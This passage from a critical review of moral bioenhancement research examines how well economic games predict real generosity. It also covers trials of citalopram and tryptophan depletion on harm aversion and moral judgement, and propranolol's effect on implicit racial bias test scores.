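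Cronbach's alpha for the eight rounds of the prisoner's dilemma was 0.80, which implies a reliability of only about 0.33 for one round. Raising reliability from 0.33 to 0.80 should multiply the correlation by about 1.55, from 0.11 to 0.17, which matches what Haesevoets and colleagues found. A single round of the public goods game, in which players choose an amount instead of yes or no, already has a reliability of about 0.75. Adding rounds therefore improves its reliability much less, and nearly all of the gain in its correlation came from combining the behaviours.

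The same formula can estimate the correlation without measurement error. The combined behaviour score had a reliability of 0.81. If both it and the prisoner's dilemma were perfectly reliable, their correlation would be about 0.35 instead of 0.28. Aggregation therefore raises the shared variance for this game from about 1% to 8%, and perfect measurement would raise it only to about 12%. Most of the gap between the games and the good deeds is not random error. It probably comes in part from the beliefs, norms and concern for appearances described earlier. These don't average out because they push a player's choices in the same direction in all eight rounds, as optimism about strangers does.

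A more serious problem with these figures is that the students reported their own behaviour, or what they would be willing to do, and nobody watched them do it. People who like to look good may both cooperate in games and exaggerate how much they recycle, which would produce a correlation even if cooperation in the games had no link to actual recycling. In the London study, the games correlated weakly with what volunteers said about their past behaviour but hardly at all with what they did on the way out. Haesevoets and colleagues conclude that earlier verdicts on the games were too pessimistic. They may be right, but their case would be much stronger if a repeat of their analysis with a dozen observed behaviours per person gave the same result.

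Even so, enhancement researchers should take the advice to use more rounds. Many trials still rely on a single decision per game, and extra rounds take a few minutes and cost very little.

### Where economists expect the games to work

The evidence is hard to interpret partly because researchers had not agreed in advance what the games should predict. They have linked them to behaviours such as shrimp fishing, beer drinking and registering library books. A game's defenders can therefore dismiss a failed prediction by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, or justify a successful one by finding an analogy afterwards.

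Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to fix this by first collecting researchers' expectations about which real-world behaviours the games relate to. They read 52 papers from the leading economics journals that used the games and recorded every real-world setting that the original researchers had connected with them, then used ChatGPT to do the same for 433 papers from six other journals. They also surveyed 89 people on the mailing list of the main association of experimental economists, who suggested settings for each game and rated how closely they expected 22 categories of behaviour to relate to the games. The survey included two further categories as decoys, retirement saving and avoiding financial information, and the economists rated both lowest, which suggests that they were taking the task seriously.

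When Navarro-Martinez and Pirla combined all the sources, social and household interactions ranked first, followed by charity, political and social issues, and the dynamics of groups and teams. The expectations also differed sensibly between games. Charity accounted for 48% of the survey's suggestions for the dictator game, and negotiations for 23% of those for the ultimatum game. The economists often associated the trust game with financial markets and investment, and the public goods game with environmental policy and taxation.

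These are opinions, which Navarro-Martinez and Pirla present as a guide for future tests, but they also help in interpreting the earlier results. The most widely expected link is between the dictator game and charity, yet in London dictator gifts did not correlate significantly with any of the three kinds of donation. The category that came top covers how people treat their partners, friends and colleagues, whereas all five London situations involved a stranger with a request. The studies of strangers barely cover this category, although it includes much of what we mean when we call somebody a good person.

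### Differences between people and changes within a person

These correlations all compare different people, whereas an enhancement trial is meant to change each participant. A correlation between people can have the opposite sign from the effect of changing one of them. For example, fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who forces herself to type faster will make more mistakes.

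A made-up example shows how this would affect a trial. Suppose a drug raises giving in a dictator game by 0.5 SD, and that giving correlates with generous behaviour in daily life at 0.14. The obvious prediction is that daily generosity will rise by 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 SD, which is tiny. But this assumes that the drug changes the score through the same mixture of causes that makes people differ in the first place. Suppose that concern for others accounts for a fifth of the variance in game scores, that the rest comes from things like wealth, optimism and attention to norms, and that concern is the only reason why the game predicts anything. There are then two extreme possibilities:

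- If the drug works entirely through concern, concern must rise by about 1.1 SD to move the score by 0.5 SD. Daily generosity then rises by about 0.35 SD, five times the obvious prediction.
- If the drug works entirely through carelessness with money, concern does not change at all, and neither does daily generosity.

A low correlation across people between behaviour in the games and behaviour outside the laboratory therefore does not prove that the games are useless in trials. If volunteers give different amounts mainly because some are richer than others, comparisons between them are distorted. This does not affect a trial like the one by Borissova and colleagues, in which each person plays once after the drug and once after the placebo, with the same bank balance. Nor would a high correlation guarantee that the games are useful in trials, because under Goodhart's law it could weaken once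 game scores became a target.

The only way to find out is to give people the treatment and see whether both their scores and their behaviour outside the games change. No enhancement trial has done this. It would not be especially difficult, since researchers could follow the London study and have an assistant with a collecting bucket wait outside the testing room. If a drug wears off within hours, the assistant would have to approach the volunteers while it was still working. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.35 SD rise in the example, the trial would need roughly 130 people in each group. For the 0.07 SD rise, it would need about 3,200 in each group.

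## Serotonin drugs, moral dilemmas and the ultimatum game

Serotonin is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, and people with lower serotonin function tend to be more aggressive. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) cites a meta-analysis of 175 samples, with more than 6,500 participants, that found this link reliably but could not explain why it varied between studies. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which are widely prescribed antidepressants, stop cells from reabsorbing the serotonin they release, so it keeps acting for longer. If this made people less willing to hurt one another, SSRIs would be an obvious candidate for moral enhancement, and they were one of four kinds of drug covered in a review of the field that NC State (2017) announced. In the central experiments, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her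 collaborators looked for changes in harm aversion, which is how much a person will give up to avoid causing pain.

### Citalopram, trolleys and unfair offers

Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, gave each volunteer the SSRI citalopram, the drug atomoxetine and a placebo on separate occasions. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which treatment was given on each occasion. There were 24 healthy volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Atomoxetine acts on a different chemical messenger, noradrenaline, so the researchers could check whether any effect was specific to serotonin. As in the MDMA trial, everyone took every treatment, so lasting differences between people could not distort the comparison.

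The volunteers judged moral dilemmas, some like the push version of the trolley problem and some like the switch version. After citalopram they were less likely than after atomoxetine or the placebo to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was personal and vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers as responders in the ultimatum game after citalopram. Crockett and her colleagues attributed both results to a stronger aversion to harming people, since rejecting an offer takes money away from the proposer.

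Citalopram strongly changed the moral judgements of volunteers who scored high on a questionnaire about their own empathy, but barely changed those of low scorers. Its effect in the ultimatum game also varied with empathy. This would matter for enhancement, because the people whom enhancers would most like to change are presumably not the most empathic. But dividing 24 volunteers into two groups leaves about a dozen in each, and a couple of unusual people could produce a difference like this.

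Serotonin drugs might also change people's answers to moral dilemmas without changing their moral opinions. Siegel and Crockett suggest that serotonin strengthens an automatic tendency to hold back when something unpleasant is in view. Most studies describe a harmful act, such as pushing a man to his death, and ask whether it is permissible, so a person who holds back will say no. They describe an experiment, without any drug, that separated this tendency from moral opinion. People in a negative mood were more likely to say that harming one person to save many was not permissible. But when asked whether it was permissible *not* to harm the one person, they were also more likely to say no, which now counted as support for the sacrifice. With the usual question, a drug that merely made volunteers more likely to say no would therefore look like one that made them more averse to harm. Researchers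 could guard against this by asking half of the questions the other way round.

### Imagined sacrifices and real ones

The volunteers in 2010 only imagined killing somebody. Researchers have since tried to find out whether people do what their answers to such dilemmas suggest. *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) describes two earlier attempts. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and two colleagues led volunteers to believe that they were deciding how to distribute electric shocks among mice, although no mouse received any. These volunteers made significantly fewer deontological choices, meaning choices that follow a moral rule whatever the consequences, than other people who only said what they would do. But in 2015, another team let participants divert meals between children in an orphanage and found no difference between what people did and what they judged to be right.

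Bénabou and colleagues used a trolley problem in which participants chose between saving three people and saving one. The choices affected how many human lives would actually be saved, although the lives were statistical, not those of identifiable people. About 25% of participants refused to sacrifice one for three, about the same as when the question was hypothetical. This does not refute Bostyn's result, because that involved mice, and mice and people are different enough that the findings could both hold. It is still encouraging for researchers who use dilemmas, because it suggests that their volunteers are not just trying to look good.

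Bénabou and colleagues then tested whether answers to the trolley problem predict anything else. Their 593 participants, mostly students, took part online. Given a choice between sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer and €2 to another participant, 93% chose the charity. In separate versions, the researchers then made the donation depend on lying to somebody, bribing somebody or anonymously making a morally repugnant statement. The share who refused ranged from 20% in the bribery game to 44% for the statement.

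Refusing to push the man did not reliably go with refusing to lie or bribe, though it should have if the refusal came from a general respect for moral rules. Trolley choices had a correlation of 0.16 with choices in the lying game, and their correlations with the ten other games were all below 0.06 and not significant. When the same people played a dictator game, a trust game, a public goods game and other tests of concern for others a week later, those who had refused the sacrifice were neither kinder nor more selfish than the rest. Giving in the dictator game, by contrast, had correlations of between 0.2 and 0.65 with the other five tests of generosity.

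The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, but its sample was large and the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance. Like the correlations between games and field behaviour, its results come from comparing different people, so a drug could still shift all these choices at once. But the results undermine the assumption that a dilemma score reflects a broad trait, so a drug that changes the score may have changed only how people think about trolley problems.

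### Putting a price on pain

Crockett's next major drug experiment avoided several of these problems. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, note that hypothetical judgements may not predict real moral decisions, and they offered volunteers real money for real electric shocks. In the first of two parallel studies, 89 healthy people took either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. In the second, 86 people took either a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, another chemical messenger. Unlike in 2010, each person took only one treatment.

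Two volunteers came to each session but never saw each other. The researchers first set a level of shock to the wrist that each volunteer found mildly painful but tolerable. A volunteer acting as decider then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The money always went to the decider, while the shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out.

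The choices also varied in what happened if the decider did nothing for six seconds. Sometimes pressing a key brought more shocks and more money, and sometimes it brought fewer shocks and less money. A drug that only made people slower to act would reduce shocks in the first kind of choice but not in the second, so the design could distinguish reluctance to act from concern about harm, which the 2010 dilemmas could not.

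To turn the choices into a score, the researchers fitted a model to each person's decisions. In its simplest form, the value of switching from the default option to the alternative is

ΔV = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is the person's harm aversion. If κ is 0, the decider will accept any number of shocks for more money. As κ approaches 1, she will give up larger and larger sums to prevent a single shock. Each person has one κ for shocks to herself and another for shocks to the stranger. The full model also allows for loss aversion, so that losing 50p can weigh more than gaining 50p, and for some randomness in people's choices. It correctly predicted about 84% of them.

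A price per shock follows from the formula. A decider is indifferent between the two options when ΔV is zero, and if we ignore loss aversion, this happens when

Δm / Δs = κ / (1 − κ)

A person with a κ of 0.375 has a price of 0.375 / 0.625, or £0.60 per shock if the money is in pounds. The table gives the average prices that Crockett and colleagues reported and the approximate κ each would imply.

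| | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to oneself | 35p (κ about 0.26) | 60p (κ about 0.38) |
| Shock to a stranger | 44p (κ about 0.31) | 73p (κ about 0.42) |

Volunteers on the placebo demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, a pattern the researchers call hyperaltruism. Citalopram raised both amounts by more than half. Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger than people on the placebo.

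Whether citalopram also made people more hyperaltruistic depends on the scale. On the placebo, people would pay 9p more to prevent a shock to a stranger than to prevent one to themselves, and on citalopram they would pay 13p more. As a percentage, the gap shrank slightly, from 26% to 22%. The researchers define hyperaltruism as the difference between the κ values for strangers and self, which hardly changed. Their definition is reasonable, since the drug seems to have increased the weight people gave to pain in general, but a team that wanted to report a rise in altruism could have measured the gap in pence.

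Levodopa, by contrast, did not significantly change the price of either kind of shock, but it reduced the difference between them, and people on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on the placebo. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect on hyperaltruism only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040) and did not reach it when the researchers counted shocks directly instead of using the model (p = 0.084). A direct test also found no significant difference between the two drugs' effects on hyperaltruism, so the experiment does not establish that levodopa reduces hyperaltruism and citalopram leaves it unchanged.

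The citalopram result is more robust. The drug did not change how much pain people could stand, and volunteers could not tell whether they had taken it, which is rare for a psychoactive drug. It made some people feel more feeble, troubled and incompetent, but these changes were not significant after correction for the number of feelings tested. The effect on harm aversion remained significant after the researchers adjusted for these feelings, though only just (p = 0.047 for self and 0.049 for the stranger). The effects were roughly 0.6 SD for shocks to oneself and 0.5 SD for shocks to the stranger. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.6 SD, so a larger trial might well find a smaller effect.

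### Which direction counts as better

For each of these experiments, someone has to decide whether a higher or lower score counts as moral improvement. Citalopram made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Kantians would approve, since they think we must never use a person merely as a means, but utilitarians would object. The effect therefore fails Douglas's test, which requires a change to be an improvement on every plausible moral theory.

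Psychologists can avoid the philosophical dispute by asking whom people trust. Bénabou and colleagues point to studies in which people rated those who refuse to sacrifice one person as more moral and trustworthy. But their own data showed no such link between refusing and actual behavior, so this reputation may be undeserved.

The ultimatum game has the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose a proposer offers £1 of £5 and keeps the rest. A responder who accepts might be showing forbearance, since both players end up richer and she doesn't hold a grudge. Or she might be tolerating an injustice that she ought to resist, in which case the next responder will probably get £1 as well. An employee who shrugs when her manager underpays the whole team is not obviously a better person than a colleague who complains. In 2010, Crockett and colleagues called citalopram's effects prosocial, but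 also pointed out that rejecting an unfair offer enforces a fairness norm.

In *Impulsive Choice and Altruistic Punishment Are Correlated*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues describe two main views of why people reject unfair offers. Rejection is either a deliberate defence of a norm, which takes self-control, or an impulsive act of anger. They found that lowering serotonin increased both rejections and impulsive choices, which favours the impulsive view and would make fewer rejections look like an improvement. However, another of the group's experiments, *Serotonin modulates behavioral reactions to unfairness*, found that people with lowered serotonin rejected more unfair offers without any change in mood or in their ability to hold back a response. Rejections may not reflect a taste for justice or revenge. Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021), in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects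 increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, cite a series of experiments in which rejection rates were unrelated to choices in other games or to how vengeful people said they were.

Judging by the two results from 2010, a utilitarian would say that citalopram made people worse at the dilemmas but better at the ultimatum game, at least if nobody learns from rejections to make fairer offers. Someone who believes that we must never kill the innocent and must always stand up to unfairness would say the reverse. Both changes count as improvements only if avoiding harm matters more than saving lives and more than fairness, which is controversial.

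The shock experiment is better in this respect, because hardly anybody thinks it's good to hurt a stranger for extra pocket money. If citalopram had only made volunteers require more money to shock a stranger, it would be a good candidate for a moral improvement. But it had just as large an effect on the money they required to accept shocks themselves, and turning down money to avoid a mild shock isn't a moral achievement. Crockett and colleagues conclude that serotonin probably affects how people weigh unpleasant outcomes against rewards in general, and the response times fit this. Volunteers normally decided faster when one option was much better than the other, and citalopram weakened this effect, as one would expect if it made them more cautious.

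A consequentialist might count a general caution about pain as a moral improvement, because strangers would get fewer shocks. The case is weaker on Douglas's definition, which concerns motives, because the volunteers' concern for others has not grown relative to their concern for themselves. General caution could also make people behave worse when acting morally means accepting pain or risk for someone else, such as by stepping into a fight or donating a kidney. Volunteers always traded pain against money and never had to choose between their own pain and the stranger's, so the experiment can't show whether citalopram would make them more or less willing to suffer for someone.

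It is not clear that hyperaltruism is a virtue. A strict utilitarian gives everybody's pain the same weight, including her own, so she would want the same payment to shock a stranger as to shock herself. The levodopa group came closer to this than the placebo group did, although the researchers saw the change as a shift towards antisocial behaviour. Equal weights are impartial, but the people on levodopa moved towards them partly by giving the stranger more shocks for money. Crockett and colleagues also suggest that hyperaltruism may come from people being cautious when they do not know how much a shock hurts a stranger. If so, a drug that made people surer of themselves could reduce hyperaltruism without making them less kind.

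Raising serotonin can also make some moral judgements harsher. In *Tryptophan-enriched diet or 5-hydroxytryptophan supplementation given in a randomized controlled trial*, Zamoscik, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) gave 77 healthy adults 5-HTP, which the body turns into serotonin, and on another day a placebo. The volunteers read stories and rated how reprehensible the characters' behaviour was. After 5-HTP, they gave harsher ratings to characters who had tried and failed to do harm. This might show better moral judgement, because these characters intended harm and failed only by chance, or it might show that the volunteers had become more punitive.

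### Later tests and the problem of single doses

Several experiments have tested whether serotonin affects cooperation. Siegel and Crockett describe one in which people who took citalopram for two weeks behaved less selfishly in a modified prisoner's dilemma, and another in which lowering serotonin reduced cooperation. They caution that cooperation also depends on what people expect of their partners.

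Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, report a preregistered trial. They published their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. They gave 41 healthy volunteers 20 mg of citalopram or a placebo; the Covid-19 pandemic kept them from reaching their target of 44. In a prisoner's dilemma, the citalopram group made 20 percentage points more cooperative choices. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 37 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The researchers had also predicted that citalopram would make people learn more positive things about themselves, but found no evidence of this.

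The payoffs in this game were unusual, too. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector took all the points, and if both defected, neither got any. A player who expected her opponent to defect therefore lost nothing by cooperating. With more typical payoffs, two defectors each earn something, so she would have earned less by cooperating. The opponent was also a computer simulation, so nobody gained from the extra cooperation. The result agrees with the earlier work, but it is not strong evidence that citalopram makes people more willing to sacrifice their own interests.

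Other researchers have lowered serotonin instead, using tryptophan depletion. The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. Volunteers drink a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan, and their serotonin production falls for several hours. Bengart and colleagues used this method in a study of 49 men, about half of whom got a placebo drink that contained tryptophan. The men played the Hawk-Dove game, in which two players each choose an aggressive strategy (Hawk) or a cooperative one (Dove). If both choose Hawk, neither earns anything. If only one does, he gets €10 and the other gets €2.50.

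The researchers also asked the men what they expected their opponents to do, which addresses the problem that Siegel and Crockett had raised. A man who expects his opponent to choose Hawk earns more by choosing Dove. Choosing Hawk costs him €2.50 but deprives the opponent of €10, so it amounts to paying for revenge. Depletion made this choice more common but did not significantly change what the men expected. Bengart and colleagues concede that their sample is too small for strong conclusions. They also asked about expectations only after the games, when the men may have adjusted their answers to fit their choices.

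Kanen, Arntz and colleagues (2021), in *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, measured emotions instead of choices. They showed 73 volunteers cartoons in which one person harmed another, deliberately or by accident, and asked how they would feel as the victim or the person responsible. Serotonin depletion strengthened emotions overall. It mainly increased guilt in volunteers with high empathy scores, and annoyance in those with high scores for psychopathic traits.

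This result complicates the idea that more serotonin makes people more moral. Guilt usually counts as a moral emotion, and Kanen and colleagues cite evidence that it encourages people to make amends, yet lowering serotonin increased guilt in the most empathic people. The evidence for the link with empathy is fairly thin. The correlation between empathy and guilt was 0.39 after depletion and 0.27 after the placebo, and with fewer than 40 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The researchers relied instead on a complicated interaction between serotonin, empathy, responsibility and intention, and they did not adjust for the number of tests they ran.

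Kanen and colleagues also point out that a single dose of an SSRI such as citalopram can lower serotonin in some of the regions to which serotonin cells project, although researchers generally assume that SSRIs raise it. A volunteer who has taken one capsule may therefore not be a good model of a person who takes one every day. The ultimatum game results suggest that the single dose did raise serotonin where it mattered for that task, because citalopram reduced rejections and serotonin depletion increased them. But both experiments were small, with 24 volunteers in the citalopram trial and, according to a second summary in NEJM Clinician, 20 in the depletion trial.

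A longer trial would be more informative. The University of Oxford has registered one, the *Effort and Antidepressant Study Test*, in which 50 healthy volunteers will take either 10 mg of escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, or a placebo every day for a week. They will then decide how much effort to put in for rewards for themselves and for other people. The team planned to run the trial between January and September 2025, but the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting in June 2026.

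Its most useful feature is that it compares effort for oneself with effort for others. Meyniel and colleagues, in *A specific role for serotonin in overcoming effort cost*, found that volunteers taking escitalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, squeezed a handgrip for longer to earn money for themselves. If escitalopram makes effort feel easier in general, people will also work harder for others without caring more about them. Researchers who measured only effort for others would mistake this for kindness, just as they would mistake general caution for concern in a shock experiment without the self condition.

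### A practical dead end?

Harris Wiseman, a critic of moral bioenhancement, argued in 2014 that SSRIs are a "practical dead end" for it. His objections were mostly about safety and reliability. Serotonin has many functions throughout the body, so a drug that raises it everywhere cannot target moral behaviour. He also cited reports that SSRIs can cause a severe restlessness linked to the irritability and aggression that enhancers hope to reduce. In his view, SSRIs might help some psychiatric patients, but calling this moral enhancement adds nothing. He later extended the argument to other treatments in a book, *The Myth of the Moral Brain*. According to Metapsychology's review, he holds that present biomedical methods cannot change behaviour reliably enough to do what Persson and Savulescu want.

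One reply, *SSRIs as a Component of, Rather Than Exclusive Means to, Moral Enhancement* (2014), argues that a drug could be useful as part of a larger programme even if it fails alone. The philosopher Vojin Rakić replied that Wiseman wrongly assumes moral enhancement technologies are already as good as they will ever be. He thinks enhancement should be voluntary and should strengthen people's motivation to do what they already believe is right. Wiseman answered that this is too optimistic and ignores what is possible now.

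Rakić is right that a poor drug today does not rule out a better one later, but the experiments so far do not show that SSRIs are a promising place to start. He also concedes that strengthening moral motivation can work only in a limited number of morally unambiguous cases. Neither the trolley problem nor the ultimatum game is such a case, although hurting a stranger for money and unprovoked violence are. Crockett has warned against overstating her results, noting that nobody had shown in the laboratory that SSRIs make healthy people less inclined to assault others. SSRIs can reduce aggression in some patients, but apparently more when it is impulsive than when it is planned.

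Even if Wiseman is right about enhancement, the effects of SSRIs on moral choices would still matter, because many people already take these drugs for other reasons. Crockett and colleagues caution that citalopram probably affects patients differently from healthy volunteers. *Disease, Normality and Current Pharmacological Moral Modification*, a reply to an earlier comment by Crockett, questions whether the difference is so great, since many people on antidepressants may have symptoms unrelated to abnormal serotonin. Researchers could test this by giving the shock task to patients before they start an SSRI and again after several weeks, with a comparison group who start a different treatment. This would also test the drug as people actually take it, instead of in a single dose.

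## Implicit bias tests and the propranolol experiment

Douglas's first example of an emotion worth weakening was a strong aversion to certain racial groups. In 2012 a team at Oxford reported that one dose of propranolol, a common heart drug, reduced something close to it. Propranolol is a beta blocker, which means it blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that raises the heart rate and prepares the body for action. Doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure and stage fright.

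Asking volunteers whether they are prejudiced reveals little, because few people admit to prejudice and some sincerely believe they have none. The team therefore also used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. Researchers infer attitudes from how quickly people sort faces and words in the test.

### From reaction times to a score

In the race version of the test, faces of black and white people and positive and negative words appear one at a time on a screen. The participant sorts each of them as fast as she can by pressing a key on the left or the right. After some practice, she does two combined tasks. In the congruent task, white faces share a key with positive words and black faces share the other key with negative words. In the incongruent task, the faces swap sides, so black faces share a key with positive words. If she is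 slower in the incongruent task, researchers infer that she associates white faces more readily with good things. The score is

D = (average time in incongruent task − average time in congruent task) / SD of her response times

A participant who averages 850 milliseconds in the incongruent task and 700 in the congruent one, with a standard deviation of 300, has a D of 0.5. This standard deviation measures the spread of one person's response times, not the spread between people used in effect sizes. Mistakes add a time penalty, often 600 milliseconds. Greenwald's group interprets a score of zero as no preference, though critics have argued that the neutral point is somewhat higher.

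Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled 58 studies in which people took an IAT more than once and found an average correlation of 0.50 between their scores. About half of the variation between people on one test therefore does not last until the next. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, consider this good enough for comparing the averages of two groups but not for diagnosing one person. They compare the IAT to a blood pressure reading, which doctors repeat before they trust it. In one data set, the average of eight IATs had a retest reliability of 0.89. They warn that people tend to score further from zero on their first IAT than on later ones. If researchers tested people before and after a training course without a control group, bias would seem to fall even if the course did nothing.

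Response times also depend on more than attitudes. Several mental processes contribute to them, according to Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*. The journal editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* lists some of these, including how well people detect the correct response and overcome an association they have. A drug could change the score by changing any of these processes.

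### The propranolol trials

Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2012), in *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias*, gave 18 volunteers 40 mg of propranolol and another 18 a placebo. All were healthy and white, and most were students in Britain. Neither they nor the experimenters knew who had taken the drug. After 70 minutes the volunteers rated how warmly they felt towards various groups on a "feeling thermometer", and after two hours they took the race IAT.

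The average IAT score was 0.26 after propranolol and 1.02 after the placebo, a difference of about 0.8 SD. Propranolol also lowered heart rate by about nine beats per minute at the time of the IAT, compared with two in the placebo group. The drug did not change the volunteers' moods or their ratings of black people, Muslims, homosexuals or drug addicts.

The trial was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5 SD. The paper's abstract describes propranolol as having "abolished" implicit bias, which is too strong. In the main trials, volunteers on propranolol were still 66 milliseconds slower on average when black faces shared a key with positive words. This difference was not statistically significant, but 18 people are too few to distinguish a modest bias from none.

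The ideal score is presumably zero, not the lowest possible one, because a negative score indicates a preference for black faces. About a third of the propranolol group scored below zero, compared with nobody in the placebo group. The propranolol group's scores were also more spread out. If they roughly followed a bell curve, their average distance from zero was about 0.9, not much less than the placebo group's 1.02. The propranolol group's average score was near zero partly because positive and negative scores cancelled out.

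The spread was smaller with propranolol in the team's second trial, so this may have been a quirk of the first trial. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2015), in *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black versus white faces*, gave 40 people the same dose or a placebo and scanned their brains before the IAT. The average score was 0.46 after propranolol and 0.81 after the placebo. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction (p = 0.04). A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08. The researchers acknowledge that this result was less robust, and suggest that the drug was wearing off or that looking at faces in the scanner affected the test. Explicit attitudes again did not change.

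Propranolol probably lowers IAT scores somewhat, since both trials point the same way. But the same group ran both, and independent replication matters a great deal for a measure this noisy. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* recommends treating any result from a single administration of an implicit test as preliminary.

### Prejudice or arousal

The IAT measures response speed, and propranolol acts on the system that prepares the body to move quickly. The average response times in the 2012 trial, in milliseconds, show where the change came from.

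| | Placebo | Propranolol |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent task | 703 | 789 |
| Incongruent task | 866 | 821 |
| Difference | 163 | 32 |

Volunteers on propranolol were slower at the congruent task, which most people find easier, and this accounted for about two thirds of the narrowing. They were also faster at the incongruent task, which accounted for the rest. Neither change was significant by itself.

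If propranolol weakened the association between black faces and bad things, we would expect this pattern, because the association speeds up one task and slows down the other. But we would also expect it if the drug only made people calmer. Psychologists have long found that arousal tends to help with easy tasks and interfere with difficult ones. Calmer volunteers could therefore be slower at the easy task and faster at the hard one, which would lower their scores without changing their attitudes, an example of causal Goodhart.

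Terbeck and colleagues reply to a simpler version of the objection, that propranolol just made people sluggish. They point out that the drug did not slow responses overall, that volunteers did not report feeling drowsy, and that beta blockers had not impaired people in earlier studies of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word for a different colour. These are good reasons to doubt that explanation, but they do not rule out a change in arousal that slows one task and speeds up the other.

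When the trial came out, Chris Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, told the Science Media Centre that the drug might have affected implicit processing in general, or that the result might be a by-product of a lower heart rate. Researchers could test the first possibility with the original IAT from 1998, which compares flowers with insects. If propranolol also reduced people's preference for flowers, its effect would have little to do with race. Neither trial included such a control. Terbeck and colleagues suggest using a beta blocker that acts mainly outside the brain, such as nadolol, to test whether the effect starts in the body or the brain.

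In the 2015 scans, propranolol reduced the response to black faces, but not white ones, in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising faces. This gives some support to a more specific effect, but the team had not singled out this region in advance, and its activity did not correlate with IAT scores.

### How enhancement writers have used the result

Julian Savulescu, who had published the case for moral bioenhancement with Persson, was a researcher on both trials. The Oxford press release, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Drug 'reduces implicit racial bias,' study suggests* (2012), described the drug as affecting people's subconscious attitudes towards race. This goes further than Greenwald and colleagues, who prefer to use "implicit" to mean only that a measure is indirect, not that it reveals something unconscious. Savulescu told reporters that propranolol was not a pill to cure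 racism, but that we should understand the moral side effects of drugs that many people already take.

Neil Levy, Thomas Douglas and several members of the propranolol team developed that idea in a 2014 article, *Are You Morally Modified?*, which covers propranolol, SSRIs and drugs that affect oxytocin. They worry more about the effects existing medicines may already have on whole populations than about future enhancers. This is a more defensible use of the trial, because a possible side effect is worth investigating on weaker evidence than we would want before recommending a drug.

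Sylvia Terbeck, who led both trials, later wrote with Kathryn Francis in *The Experimental Psychology of Moral Enhancement* that the studies were not designed to test enhancement and that she and her colleagues had not considered the idea while running them. They note that the drug lowered the average score but not every participant's. Some researchers have also speculated that propranolol's effect on aggression would disappear over time, while its effect on the heart would remain.

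In another experiment, propranolol made volunteers judge harmful acts in personal dilemmas, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, as less acceptable. They gave fewer utilitarian answers even though the drug dampens emotion, and a popular theory holds that emotion is what makes people reject the push. The researchers suggested that propranolol reduces aggression and so makes people more averse to harm. A utilitarian who welcomed the lower IAT scores would have to regard the change in dilemma judgements as a step backwards.

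### Predicting discrimination

If propranolol does reduce the associations that the IAT measures, how much this matters depends on whether people with high scores treat others worse. Researchers have compared IAT scores with behavior such as how far white participants sit from a black person and Swedish managers' hiring decisions about obese applicants.

Three meta-analyses have pooled such studies. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald and three colleagues, 2009) covered consumer and political choices as well as discrimination. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Frederick Oswald and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered behaviour towards all kinds of social groups.

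| Meta-analysis | Participants | Average correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | 14,900 | 0.27 | 7.5% |
| Oswald and colleagues | 5,433 | about 0.14 | 2% |
| Kurdi and colleagues (standard IAT) | 36,071 (all implicit tests) | 0.10 | 1% |

The estimates differ partly because the topics differ. The 2009 analysis found a higher correlation for questionnaires (0.36) than for the IAT, although questionnaires did worse on socially sensitive topics. Oswald and colleagues concluded that the IAT predicted discrimination no better than simple questions about people's attitudes. Kurdi and colleagues found that IATs and questionnaires each added a little to what the other predicted. Greenwald also worked on this last analysis, so hostility to the test is unlikely to explain its low average.

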